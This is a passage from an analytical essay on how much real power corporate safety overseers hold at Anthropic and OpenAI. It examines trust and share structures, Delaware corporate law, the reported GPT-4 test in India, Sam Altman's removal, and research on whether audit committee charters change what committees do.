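Series A preferred stock came from an early funding round in 2021. Before November 2025, the founders and investors could use the first method with a simple majority of each group. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's public statement that overriding the trustees would take "sufficiently large supermajorities". AI Lab Watch considered the statement misleading if it referred to these rules, but said it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

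At least 75% of the directors also had to approve. This meant four votes on a board of five and would mean six on a board of seven, so in either case any two directors could block an amendment. Once the trust had elected several directors, they could therefore have protected its place in the certificate. But they weren't obliged to vote as the trustees wished, and the rule didn't necessarily protect the separate trust agreement.

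The certificate in force just before the offering also protected the Class T share from forced conversion. According to loops, converting it to an ordinary common share required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. Only the unpublished trust agreement could therefore still contain a way to override the trustees, and loops thought Anthropic might publish it as part of the offering.

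The percentages in the table are not a reliable guide to the current threshold. They depend partly on preferred stock, which normally converts into common stock when a company lists, and the offering introduced two new classes of stock with their own votes.

### The founders' share

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power until 2026, and that in September the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its seven co-founders. That class, Class F, consists of a single share owned by a company called Founder LLC. Like Class T, it has no economic rights, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues.

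The Class F share also votes in elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each, but all the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the vote, so Founder LLC could elect a candidate whom every public investor opposed. On the old board, preferred stock investors had their own seat, which Anthropic created in 2023 to represent their perspective directly. The founders can now decide who fills all three seats outside the trust's control.

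Financial Express reports from the amended prospectus that each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. With all seven voting, four can direct the Class F share. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for a proposal, so does the Class F share. The founders have some influence even then, because together they own or control about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting certain options and unvested stock.

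The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The founders' share and the trust thus both keep outside shareholders from forcing the company to put returns first. If the trust disagrees with the founders, what it can do depends on the seventh director.

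### The seventh director

Press accounts usually say the trust elects four of the seven directors, and The Tech Portal says so without qualification. The prospectus says only that the trust "generally" has authority over the Class T directors, and Mowshowitz notes that one of their seats is "trickier" than the rest.

According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. This is the best available explanation, but it comes from an AI-assisted digest of news reports, which is weaker evidence than the filing.

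The trust can replace its three directors on its own at any time, but it needs the committee's agreement to gain a fourth. If the three directors elected by the trust disagree with the three elected by the founders, the possible results are as follows.

| The seventh seat | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The director sides with the trust's three | 4–3 | The trust's directors win |
| The director sides with the founders' three | 4–3 | The founders' directors win |
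| Vacant, or the director abstains | 3–3 | The chief executive breaks the tie, if the earlier rule still applies |

The table assumes that directors vote with whoever elected them, but they may not. All directors owe their duties to the company, and a director the founders chose could be persuaded that a model is too dangerous to release. Similarly, Hastings or Narasimhan could think a release is justified even if the trustees are worried about it, and the trustees could respond only by replacing them.

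A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei would be harder to predict. He presumably couldn't use a casting vote to keep his job, because the earlier certificate didn't allow one where the chief executive had a conflict of interest. With the seventh seat empty, the trust's directors would win by three votes to two if he took no part. If he voted as an ordinary director and the result was 3–3, the motion would fail.

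The trust needs the committee's consent to fill the seat, so delay favours whoever is content with a vacancy. If the committee doesn't act on a nomination, the seat stays empty and the trust has no fourth vote. Removal also requires the committee's consent, which gives a sitting director some protection from trustees who dislike a particular decision. Requiring consent could produce a sensible tiebreaker whom both sides accept, but it also lets the founders reject candidates they expect to vote against them. A company can't easily make up for that later by asking the director to be independent.

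The founders obtained this position partly because of the trust's own power. Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one holder can elect most of its board, and The Standard reports that the trust's power makes Anthropic such a company. A controlled company doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee, which lets her help decide whether the trust may fill the seat that completes its majority.

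The trust would also struggle to change the committee's members. A board normally chooses committee members by majority vote, so the trust's three directors would need a fourth vote to replace them. If the seventh seat is empty, that vote can come only from a director the founders elected. Before the offering, the certificate let the trust elect all four of its directors, although an unpublished voting agreement might have restricted its choice. If the trustees left Kreps's seat vacant until the new rules took effect, they gave up a chance to fill it without the committee's consent.

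Even a secure board majority wouldn't give the trust final say over every decision. Under Delaware law, a merger usually needs approval from both directors and stockholders. The founders control the stockholder vote, so they could block a merger that the trust's directors supported, but they couldn't force one through against a majority of the board.

### How employees and founders can override the trust

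Anthropic employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares. These have no economic rights and carry votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. According to Mowshowitz, an employee's voting weight depends almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity.

These votes matter to the trust because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need the employees' help to overrule it, even though Class F has 50.1% of the general vote.

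This route differs significantly from the old certificate's method of separate approvals, under which the founders needed the agreement of investors in preferred stock, who might have wanted to weaken the trust if it threatened their returns. Morley and colleagues presented the override as a way to protect stockholders from the trustees. Under the new arrangement, the founders need the consent of the company's own staff. Employees who have pledged shares to charity may care more about Anthropic's mission than an ordinary investor does, and by refusing consent they could stop the founders from weakening the trust for a bad reason. But they also work for the founders, so they are a less independent check than an outside body would be.

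The override would be most worrying in a dispute over safety. If the trustees elected directors who wanted to delay an important model, and the seventh director agreed with them, the founders would lose the board vote but could ask employees to help curtail the trust's powers. A campaign among thousands of employees would be hard to keep quiet and might fail, but the threat of one could still influence the trustees before any vote.

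Class E expires when Class F does, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The company has also planned for the end of the Class T share. The Standard reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose, even if the share passed to someone who wasn't bound by the company's mission. The purpose would remain in the certificate, but there would be no independent body to choose directors who take it seriously.

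### The safety and risk committee

The trust's closest connection to decisions about models is through the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. The committee's two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, are directors who hold their board seats through the trust. If the trustees lost confidence in how the committee handled a risk, they could replace both directors without asking the founders. But they couldn't be sure who would fill the committee vacancies, because the whole board would normally decide that.

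It helps that neither man manages Anthropic and that Narasimhan has long experience in pharmaceuticals, where regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. Anthropic emphasised this experience when the trust appointed him, and credited him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. But the committee has only two members, and neither is an AI researcher, so they will depend on the company's staff for technical advice, much as OpenAI's committee does. The Standard's report on the filing doesn't describe a power to block a release, so the committee may not have the same authority as its counterpart at OpenAI.

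The trust has a similarly indirect role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own policy for assessing and limiting the risks of its most capable models. When Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic described the trust's work as selecting directors and giving advice. The prospectus denies the trustees authority over management and strategy, so they can influence the policy only through that advice and the directors they elect. They can urge the company to adopt a stricter safeguard, for example, but the company's leadership and board decide whether to train or release a particular model.

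### Is the trust powerless?

Critics have doubted the trust's strength since long before the offering. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) argued that it is hard to design a trust that can act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that the trust agreement could leave it without practical power even if nobody who wrote the agreement intended that. The post also warned, citing OpenAI, that real power inside an AI company may not match the documents. It objected that outsiders couldn't read the agreement, and said that if they could, they might immediately conclude that the trust had no real power.

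AI Lab Watch later read the certificate, but that answered only part of this. It found no major problem in the certificate, which it considered slightly encouraging, but the amendment rules in the trust agreement were still secret. It was also concerned that the company and some stockholders could "enforce" the trust. That power is probably less alarming than it sounds, because an enforcer can normally hold the trustees to the trust's terms but can't tell them which directors to elect.

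Anthropic and its lawyers defended the override by arguing that the trust was an experiment. If trustees with no financial stake made serious mistakes and nobody could correct them, the company might be stuck with a bad structure permanently. Anthropic also expected to learn from experience, so the required supermajorities were to rise as the trust gained power and the stakes grew. This is a reasonable argument for having some way to amend the trust, but a less convincing one for giving the founders a large role, since they run the company that the trustees are supposed to oversee.

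The trust retains some power after the offering. It can put three people of its choice on the board, where they can question management, obtain information and win votes if the seventh director supports them. But the trust can't secure a majority without the nominating committee's consent, and the founders may be able to curtail its powers if employees agree. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

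The structure protects cautious founders from investors much better than it restrains founders who have become less cautious. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that Anthropic's systems were safe and would remain under human control. If he delays a profitable model for that reason, public shareholders can't vote him out. If he releases a model that the trustees consider unsafe, they can stop him only with the support of the seventh director or a director the founders chose.

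That choice could be expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of it falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering, so it could afford some delay. A long pause would be harder to afford, and the founders would be under pressure to keep selling new models just when the trust's directors most needed a fourth vote.

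## When does a reserved power hold?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the powers of OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust depend on what Delaware's courts will enforce. Even an enforceable power is of little use if the body holding it doesn't hear about a decision in time or can't bear the consequences of saying no.

### Giving the board's powers to someone else

Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, has the board of directors manage a corporation unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A company can therefore use its certificate to give an outside body the final say over model releases. The certificate can also give some directors more votes than others, so a company could keep safety decisions within the board but let a few directors control them.

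A committee is easier to create. Under section 141(c), a board can appoint a committee of one or more of its directors and give it nearly all the board's powers. The committee can't change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote, such as most mergers. Releasing a model isn't one of those matters, so a board could give that decision entirely to a committee, though the board could normally take it back with another resolution.

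Only a company's directors can sit on a committee of its board. The SSC belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and its chair is barred from being a director of the PBC, so it can't be a committee of the PBC's board. Its approval right over the PBC rests instead on the contract between the two organisations. A panel of outside experts at any Delaware company would also need a legal basis other than board committee status for its powers.

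By default, a majority of a committee's members must attend and a majority of those present must agree, though the company can set a different number. A committee of two, like Anthropic's safety and risk committee, can therefore act only if both members attend and vote the same way. Either member could hold up a release if such a committee had an approval right, or let it go ahead by declining to object if the committee had a veto right instead.

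### The Moelis litigation

Delaware's courts and legislature have recently disagreed about whether a company can give away board powers by contract alone. The dispute began with Moelis & Company, an investment bank. The day before its shares started trading in 2014, it signed an agreement requiring its board to get written consent from the founder, Ken Moelis, before taking any of 18 kinds of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing officers, paying dividends and adopting the annual budget. A pension fund that owned shares sued in March 2023.

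Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, struck down the 18 requirements in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024). The test was whether the agreement substantially removed the directors' duty to use their own judgement, and the requirements together covered almost everything the board could do. The court distinguished them from the restrictions in an ordinary commercial contract, such as a loan that limits dividends, because the agreement allocated power inside the company and wasn't part of any business deal. The court didn't decide whether a shorter list would have been valid, and it noted that the founder could have obtained most of what he wanted through the certificate.

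The company argued that the founder had only vetoes, which left the board free to make decisions. Laster replied that these were pre-approval rights, and that rewriting them as vetoes would change nothing. The board would still propose options for the founder to accept or reject, and "the power to review is the power to decide". This argument is convincing for a founder who is also chief executive and chairman, since he will know what the board is planning and can object at once. It is less convincing for a committee of part-time directors, who may not learn of a decision until the company has carried it out.

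The Delaware General Assembly changed the law within five months. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18), which lets a corporation agree with a current or prospective stockholder not to take certain actions without the consent of a named person or body. The certificate doesn't have to mention the arrangement. The act took effect on 1 August 2024 and also covers earlier contracts, but not lawsuits already under way.

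Such a contract still has weaknesses as a basis for oversight. The company must receive something in return, and its board sets the minimum. The contract can't override the certificate, which may forbid such contracts. A court can order remedies against the corporation, but the new section doesn't authorise penalties for directors who ignore the contract. According to the act's official synopsis, directors also keep their fiduciary duties (their legal duties of care and loyalty) when they decide whether to perform the contract. A court can refuse to enforce the contract if performing it would breach those duties.

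OpenAI's contract probably qualifies, because the nonprofit is a stockholder in the PBC. If the PBC tried to cancel the SSC's rights by amending its certificate, the amendment would probably harm the nonprofit more than other stockholders and so require the nonprofit's approval. A panel of experts that owned no shares would be less secure. A company could give it consent rights under the older, general power to make contracts, but that power doesn't expressly override section 141(a), so a panel with very broad rights might face the objection that Laster raised.

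The Moelis case continued under the old law, and the company won its appeal in January 2026. In *Moelis & Company v. West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the requirements were at most voidable, because the company could have adopted them lawfully another way, such as through its certificate (Traynor, 2026). A void act is one that no procedure could make lawful. The distinction decided the case because a court can reject a challenge to a voidable act if the plaintiff waited too long, a defence called laches. Courts normally use the time limit for comparable claims as a guide. That limit was three years here, and the pension fund had sued almost nine years after the company signed the agreement. The court did not decide whether the requirements were valid.

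This makes an overseer's contract harder to challenge as it ages. By the same measure, a stockholder who thinks that OpenAI's 2025 contract takes too much power from the PBC's board has until about late 2028 to challenge its text. A later dispute over how the SSC used its power in a particular case might still reach a court. The Court of Chancery has since examined the ruling's wider effects in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*, which LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void Corporate* (2026) calls a "mini treatise" on the subject.

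### Who can sue

An overseer also needs someone able and willing to enforce its power. If the PBC ignored the SSC, the nonprofit could sue as a party to the contract. But the nonprofit's board would presumably have to authorise the suit, and nearly all its directors are also directors of the PBC, so they might be suing over a decision they had made themselves.

The public purpose of a PBC is harder to enforce. Under section 367, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors balanced profit against the other interests. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing therefore lowered the threshold. About 24,100 shares would be enough at the offering price of $83, whereas 2% of the company would cost $40 billion at its first-day valuation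 of $2 trillion. OpenAI is still unlisted, so the full 2% is still required, which was worth about $10 billion at the valuation implied by the nonprofit's stake in October 2025.

A stockholder who can afford to sue may still lose. Section 365 treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested, and not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest under this test. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company's purpose is meant to benefit, so someone harmed by an unsafe model can't sue under them, but might have other claims, such as negligence.

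Anthropic's trust depends on a separate law. Morley and colleagues say the company and long-term stockholders can enforce the trust. If no named person is willing and able to act, the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019) has the Court of Chancery appoint an enforcer, but this is unlikely to help the public while the company can act. Another provision in the Delaware Code (2025) lets the person who created the trust sue to enforce it and designate others to do so, including people not yet born. The law would thus have allowed Anthropic's trust to name an independent enforcer, such as a university or a safety organisation. As it is, if the trustees neglected their work, enforcement would be left to the company and stockholders they are supposed to oversee.

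### What the holder needs in practice

Lawsuits are slow, so an overseer mostly depends on the company complying without one. The overseer must first know which decisions fall under its power. If it relies on managers to report them, it can't tell how many go unreported. Direct access to records the company already keeps, such as logs of training runs, would let the overseer compare those records with the reports.

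The committee then needs time to consider each decision, and Delaware's default rules make hasty approval easy. Under section 141(f), a committee can act without a meeting if every member consents in writing or electronically. A member can sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, so a committee could approve a release before the final safety tests were complete. Members can withdraw their consent before it takes effect, but a bad test result won't lead them to do so unless they hear about it in time. A company that wants its committee to discuss every release can require a meeting in its certificate of incorporation or bylaws.

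Staff help a committee use that time well. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Part-time directors need this protection, but it also leaves them little legal risk if they honestly trust management's summary and approve whatever it recommends. A committee with a heavy workload and no analysts of its own to find omissions in that summary may approve decisions without examining them.

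The strength of an approval right also depends on what happens if the committee doesn't respond. Drafters can easily weaken the right by adding that silence counts as consent after, say, ten days. If the committee can't reach a decision in that time, the action goes ahead, as it would if the committee only had a veto.

The overseer must also be able to bear the consequences of carrying out its threat. If refusing would destroy the company or make the overseers lose their seats, managers may reasonably expect them to give in. A threat to delay a release by two weeks is more credible than a threat to dismiss the chief executive, even though dismissal is the greater power.

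### An example with 40 decisions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company makes 40 decisions a year that its safety committee's power covers. The committee hears of 30 and has the time and staff to examine 15. Eight of the 40 are dangerous, spread evenly among the rest, and the committee recognises and stops every dangerous decision it examines. It therefore stops three of the eight, hears of three more but can't examine them, and never hears of the other two.

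| Result after a year | Approval right, strictly applied | Approval right with rubber-stamping | Veto right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions examined | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Decisions waiting | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Unexamined decisions that go ahead | 10, without the required consent | 25, of which 15 have formal consent | 25 |
| Dangerous decisions stopped or delayed | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Harmless decisions delayed | 12 | 0 | 0 |

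The approval right, if applied strictly, stops or delays twice as many dangerous decisions as the veto right. But it also delays 12 harmless ones, and the backlog grows by 15 every year. Managers would complain, and some complaints would be justified. The committee would face growing pressure to approve the backlog in batches. If it gave in, it would catch no more dangerous decisions than with a veto.

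Rubber-stamping can be worse than a veto right. The company's records would show that the committee had approved 15 decisions it never examined, and managers could cite that approval after an accident. With a veto right, the records would show only that the committee had not objected. A committee that has to clear a backlog could limit the damage by recording which decisions it examined and which it approved unexamined for lack of time.

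More staff would remove much of the difference between the two rights. If the committee could examine all 30 decisions it hears of, it would stop the six dangerous ones under either right, and no decision would have to wait. It could achieve the same with 15 examinations if its analysts could pick out all six dangerous decisions among the 30.

If a company improves its reporting without giving the committee more staff, it may only create a longer queue of decisions awaiting review. Suppose the committee hears of all 40 decisions but can still examine only 15, chosen at random. With a veto right, it would still stop three dangerous decisions on average, because it would examine no more than before. A strictly applied approval right would stop or delay all eight dangerous decisions, but 20 harmless ones would now wait as well.

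For a committee this size, the best arrangement is probably a right to approve a short list of decisions that are hard to reverse, and a right to veto the rest. If ten decisions a year were on the list, the committee could examine all ten and five others of its choice. A narrow list would also be less vulnerable to the objection in *Moelis*, where the founder's consent rights covered nearly everything. But it would give little protection against dangerous decisions that looked routine. OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber evaluations before the Hugging Face attack may have been one of these.

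### The GPT-4 test in India

The example assumes that a company waits for consent it knows it needs. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. But according to a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, Microsoft didn't wait for the board's consent in 2022 before testing GPT-4 through its Bing search engine on users in India, who didn't know about the test.

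Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. The magazine's reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. This is a second-hand account, and it doesn't settle whether Microsoft believed it needed clearance for a limited test.

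The trial in *Musk v. Altman* drew more attention to the episode. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher then on the board, testified in a video deposition that OpenAI's mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Her remark helps explain why a director would take a missed safety review seriously, but it isn't evidence of who authorised the test.

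If the New Yorker's account is right, more staff or better reporting to the joint board would not necessarily have prevented the test. OpenAI knew enough to advise against it, but Microsoft evidently had everything it needed to run the model, so it could act first and deal with any objection later. If the two companies had made clearance a contractual condition, OpenAI could have complained of a breach, but it would have been accusing its largest investor and main supplier of computing power. If clearance was only a working practice, OpenAI may not have had a legal claim.

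A technical control would have been stronger. OpenAI could have withheld the model, or the credentials needed to run it, until the joint board consented. Microsoft would then have had to wait, whatever it thought of the board's authority. An oversight body inside a single company could use the same method if the systems that launch a model required its approval. Engineers with enough access might still get around the control, but they would have to do so deliberately, and the attempt could leave a record.

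### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Its legal power to do so was not in serious doubt, because the nonprofit's directors controlled the whole organisation and could choose its chief executive. Within five days they had agreed to bring him back, though no court had ordered them to.

The directors' reasons involved their access to information as well as safety. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley, who was on the board with Toner, testified to concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had also complained about his management. According to the same article, Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner. A part-time board that gets most of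 its information from the chief executive can't oversee him if it stops believing him, so the directors had a good reason to act.

OpenAI's board could not sustain its decision to remove Sam Altman, because most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. If the employees had left, the board would have kept its legal authority over a company with few people to build or test its models, while much the same work continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no control. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back.

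Poor preparation may also explain the reversal. In its public statement, the board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Employees and investors had little reason to accept such a costly decision on trust. The directors might have held out if they had given a fuller explanation and chosen a successor the staff supported, but their power would still have depended on people they could not order to stay.

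If the directors were mainly worried about a missed safety review, removing the chief executive was also a poor remedy. It would not have undone the test in India or kept Microsoft from running another. The power to delay a particular release addresses that problem more directly and puts the overseer at much less risk. A delay leaves the chief executive in his job and gives employees no reason to resign, so the committee can impose one and still be able to impose another. Consistent with this, Zico Kolter testified that the SSC has twice formally requested delays and that management did not push back.

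## Do written charters change what corporate boards and committees do?

OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally requested a delay, but one committee's record isn't enough to establish whether its written powers led to those requests. Researchers can compare many more cases among audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor. The New York Stock Exchange has required listed companies to have an audit committee since 1978, and Nasdaq since 1989, according to Pandit's *Assessing Audit Committee Effectiveness* (2025). By the end of 1999, both exchanges also required a written charter.

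From December 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to print the charter at least once every three years in their proxy statement, the document that stockholders receive before the annual meeting. Researchers could therefore collect thousands of charters. The Commission relaxed the rule in November 2006, and companies now only have to keep the current version on their websites. Old versions have been hard to find since then, so much of the best evidence is about 20 years old.

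### What committees report doing

*Disclosures in Audit Committee Charters and Reports* (Carcello, Hermanson and Neal, 2002) examined a random sample of 150 proxy statements from spring 2001, soon after the rule took effect. It found that the duties listed in the charters differed from the work the committees reported doing. Committees generally reported what the rules required, such as discussing the financial statements with management. Voluntary reporting was more common at banks and other deposit-takers, larger companies, companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and those with more independent committees.

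The difference doesn't prove that committees neglected their duties, because a committee can do something without reporting it. Carcello and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the companies that disclosed more had more active committees or only a stronger commitment to disclosure. But outsiders can't make even this limited comparison for OpenAI, which has published neither the resolution that sets out its safety committee's duties nor a regular account of the committee's work.

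Directors themselves give a more favourable picture. *The scope of audit committee oversight and financial reporting reliability* (Ashraf, Choudhary and Jaggi, 2019) reports interviews with directors who together chaired or served on ten audit committees. They said that committees follow their charters closely and perform every duty listed. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and a director who admitted to skipping a duty could invite a lawsuit.

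Böhm, Bollen and Hassink (2016), in *Audit committee charter scope*, looked for signs of effort instead. According to Ashraf and colleagues, they counted the separate responsibilities in the charters of 202 companies in the United States, Europe and Australia in 2010. Committees with more responsibilities met more often where disclosure rules were strict, but the scope of a charter was not significantly related to the committee's activity where disclosure was voluntary.

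One explanation is that companies take a charter more seriously if outsiders can read it and compare it with what the committee does. But countries with strict disclosure rules may also have tougher regulators or more lawsuits, and either could make committees more active. If disclosure matters, the unpublished texts at OpenAI and Anthropic may have less effect than their strong wording suggests.

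The number of meetings is also a poor measure of good oversight. A committee may meet more often because it is diligent or because the company is in trouble, and eight short meetings may achieve no more than four long ones. Ashraf and colleagues identified 57 studies that compared the number of audit committee meetings with some measure of effectiveness. Of these, 58% found no relationship, 37% found a positive one and 5% found a negative one.

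### Clear mandates and earnings management

A better test is whether companies with clearer charters have more reliable accounts. Chtourou, Bédard and Courteau tested this in *Corporate Governance and Earnings Management* (2001), using American companies' accounts for 1996. Earnings management means using accounting choices to make profits look higher or lower than the company's performance justifies. Managers may raise profits to hide a bad year, or lower them so they can report more in a later year.

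The study's measure is based on accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations bring in. Most accruals are innocent. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in January, for example, the company records the profit before it receives the cash. The researchers therefore estimated the accruals that each company would normally have, using other companies in its industry:

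total accruals = a + b₁ × change in sales + b₂ × fixed assets + residual

They divided every term by the company's total assets at the end of the previous year to make large and small companies comparable. They estimated a, b₁ and b₂ with a separate regression for each industry. The residual, called discretionary accruals, is the part of accruals that sales and fixed assets don't explain. A large residual suggests that managers may have adjusted the profits.

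Chtourou and colleagues calculated residuals for 3,451 companies and selected 300 with complete records on their boards: the 100 with the largest positive residuals, the 100 with the largest negative ones and 100 with residuals close to zero. A company counted as having a clear mandate if its proxy statement made the audit committee responsible for overseeing both the financial statements and the external audit. Companies with such a mandate were less likely to be in either extreme group, after the researchers controlled for company size, choice of auditor and other features of the board. Their 2004 journal version reports the same association.

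This is encouraging for anyone drafting a charter, particularly because a fully independent audit committee made no clear difference by itself. The mandate was short and specific, and it covered the two duties most relevant to manipulated profits. An earlier survey by Kalbers and Fogarty, cited in the study, found that a formal written charter is important to an audit committee's power.

But the sample exaggerates the contrast between companies, since it leaves out the large majority with ordinary residuals. The 100 companies with residuals near zero were also larger than the others and typically had positive profits and cash flow, while the extreme groups had negative cash flow. A growing or struggling company can have unusual accruals without any manipulation, and the controls may not have fully removed the effect of these differences. Companies also did not yet have to publish their charters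 in 1996. A committee could have had a clear mandate that the proxy statement did not mention, so the study may partly have measured how well companies informed their stockholders.

### Longer charters and corrected accounts

Ashraf and colleagues collected many more charters, about 10,000 from proxy statements filed between 2000 and 2006. They could use 5,629 of them, each from one company in one year, to study restatements. A company issues a restatement when it finds that accounts it has already published were wrong. The researchers measured how much a committee had to do by the length of its charter.

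The average charter grew from 1,022 words before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to 1,974 afterwards. The act made audit committees directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, so at least some of the added text described real new duties. Ashraf and colleagues also read 100 charters closely and found that many of the topics, such as taxes and computer controls, went beyond what any rule required.

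Companies with longer charters had fewer restatements. A charter longer by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, was associated with a likelihood of restatement 1.4 percentage points lower, or about 8% of the average rate. This implies that roughly one set of accounts in six was restated. The association was stronger at companies with foreign income, whose accounts are more complex, and at companies whose committees met more often. A longer charter may therefore do little unless the committee spends enough time on its duties.

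Restatements are also an imperfect measure because they only capture errors that someone finds. A careful committee may prevent errors but also find more of those that remain than a careless one would. This could make good committees look worse than they are, so the true benefit could be larger than 8%.

Ashraf and colleagues also examined whether committees could have too many duties. In a 2015 poll by the accounting firm KPMG, 40% of audit committee members said it was increasingly difficult to fulfil all their responsibilities. The researchers divided the charters into five groups by length and concluded that the benefit was strongest among the longest. Their results give no sign that long charters do harm, but they don't show that the longest are best. The difference between the longest and shortest groups fell just short of the usual standards of statistical significance, and the longest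 group did not differ significantly from the three in between.

The content of a charter made more difference. The researchers counted terms related to internal controls (the checks a company uses to keep its records accurate) and terms related to financial risks such as debt and currency trading. They adjusted both counts for charter length and compared them with restatements and audit fees. Higher fees usually mean that the auditor did more work.

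| Feature of the charter | Restatements | Audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| Longer text | Fewer | Higher |
| More emphasis on internal controls | Fewer | Higher |
| More emphasis on financial risk | More | Lower |

Ashraf, Choudhary and Jaggi argue that overseeing internal controls is part of an audit committee's main job, while managing financial risk distracts from it. The version of their paper published in *Management Science*, *Are Audit Committees Overloaded?* (2024), concentrates on this distraction. They report that the association between financial risk duties and restatements was weaker where a committee had more directors to share the work or an expert auditor. It was stronger where the directors sat on several boards or the auditor was busy with other clients. Committees with these duties also met more often and lost more members. A shortage of time and attention would produce this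 pattern.

I would not put much weight on the word counts alone. In the 2019 sample, the average charter used only about one of the financial risk terms, so one more mention of "debt" or "investments" could change a company's score a lot. Companies that trade in currencies and derivatives also have good reason to mention them in the charter, and their accounts are harder to get right, so they might have more restatements even if the extra duties didn't distract anyone.

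Still, the finding is relevant because boards keep adding to audit committees' work. Pandit compares two General Electric proxy statements. The 2001 statement summarised the audit committee's job in four duties, all connected with audits and financial controls. By 2021 the committee's key responsibilities also included cybersecurity and company-wide risk management. EY's *How board committee responsibilities and structures are changing* finds that 77% of S&P 500 companies mentioned cybersecurity when describing their audit committee's responsibilities in 2024, up from about a quarter in 2019, while only 2% mentioned AI.

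An AI developer could repeat this mistake by giving its safety committee every subject that sounds like risk. Zico Kolter describes a broad scope for his committee at OpenAI, from weapons to mental health, which may be reasonable because all these harms come from the models. Adding the company's data privacy or financial risks would be harder to justify, at least without more members or staff. The developer could give those subjects to another committee so that the safety committee can spend its time on training, testing and release.

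### Why careful companies may simply write better charters

All these studies compare companies that chose much of what their charters contain. A company with honest managers and competent accountants is likely to produce reliable accounts, and it may also write its charter more carefully. Careful charters would then be associated with reliable accounts even if they did nothing to make the accounts reliable.

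An example with invented numbers shows how easily this could mislead researchers. Suppose that 10% of 100 careful companies and 25% of 100 careless ones restate their accounts, and that charters have no effect on any of them. Half of the 200 companies write long charters, and the table shows what happens as the mix of careful and careless companies in that half changes.

| Who writes the 100 long charters | Restatements with a long charter | Restatements with a short charter | Apparent benefit |
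|---|---|---|---|
| 50 careful, 50 careless | 17.5% | 17.5% | None |
| 55 careful, 45 careless | 16.75% | 18.25% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 80 careful, 20 careless | 13% | 22% | 9 percentage points |

In the middle row, careful companies are only slightly more likely to write long charters, yet the apparent benefit is about as large as in the 2019 study. That study controlled for many differences between companies, including directors' accounting expertise, board independence and the number of committee meetings. These controls would remove some of the false benefit, but no public record shows how seriously managers take their accounts.

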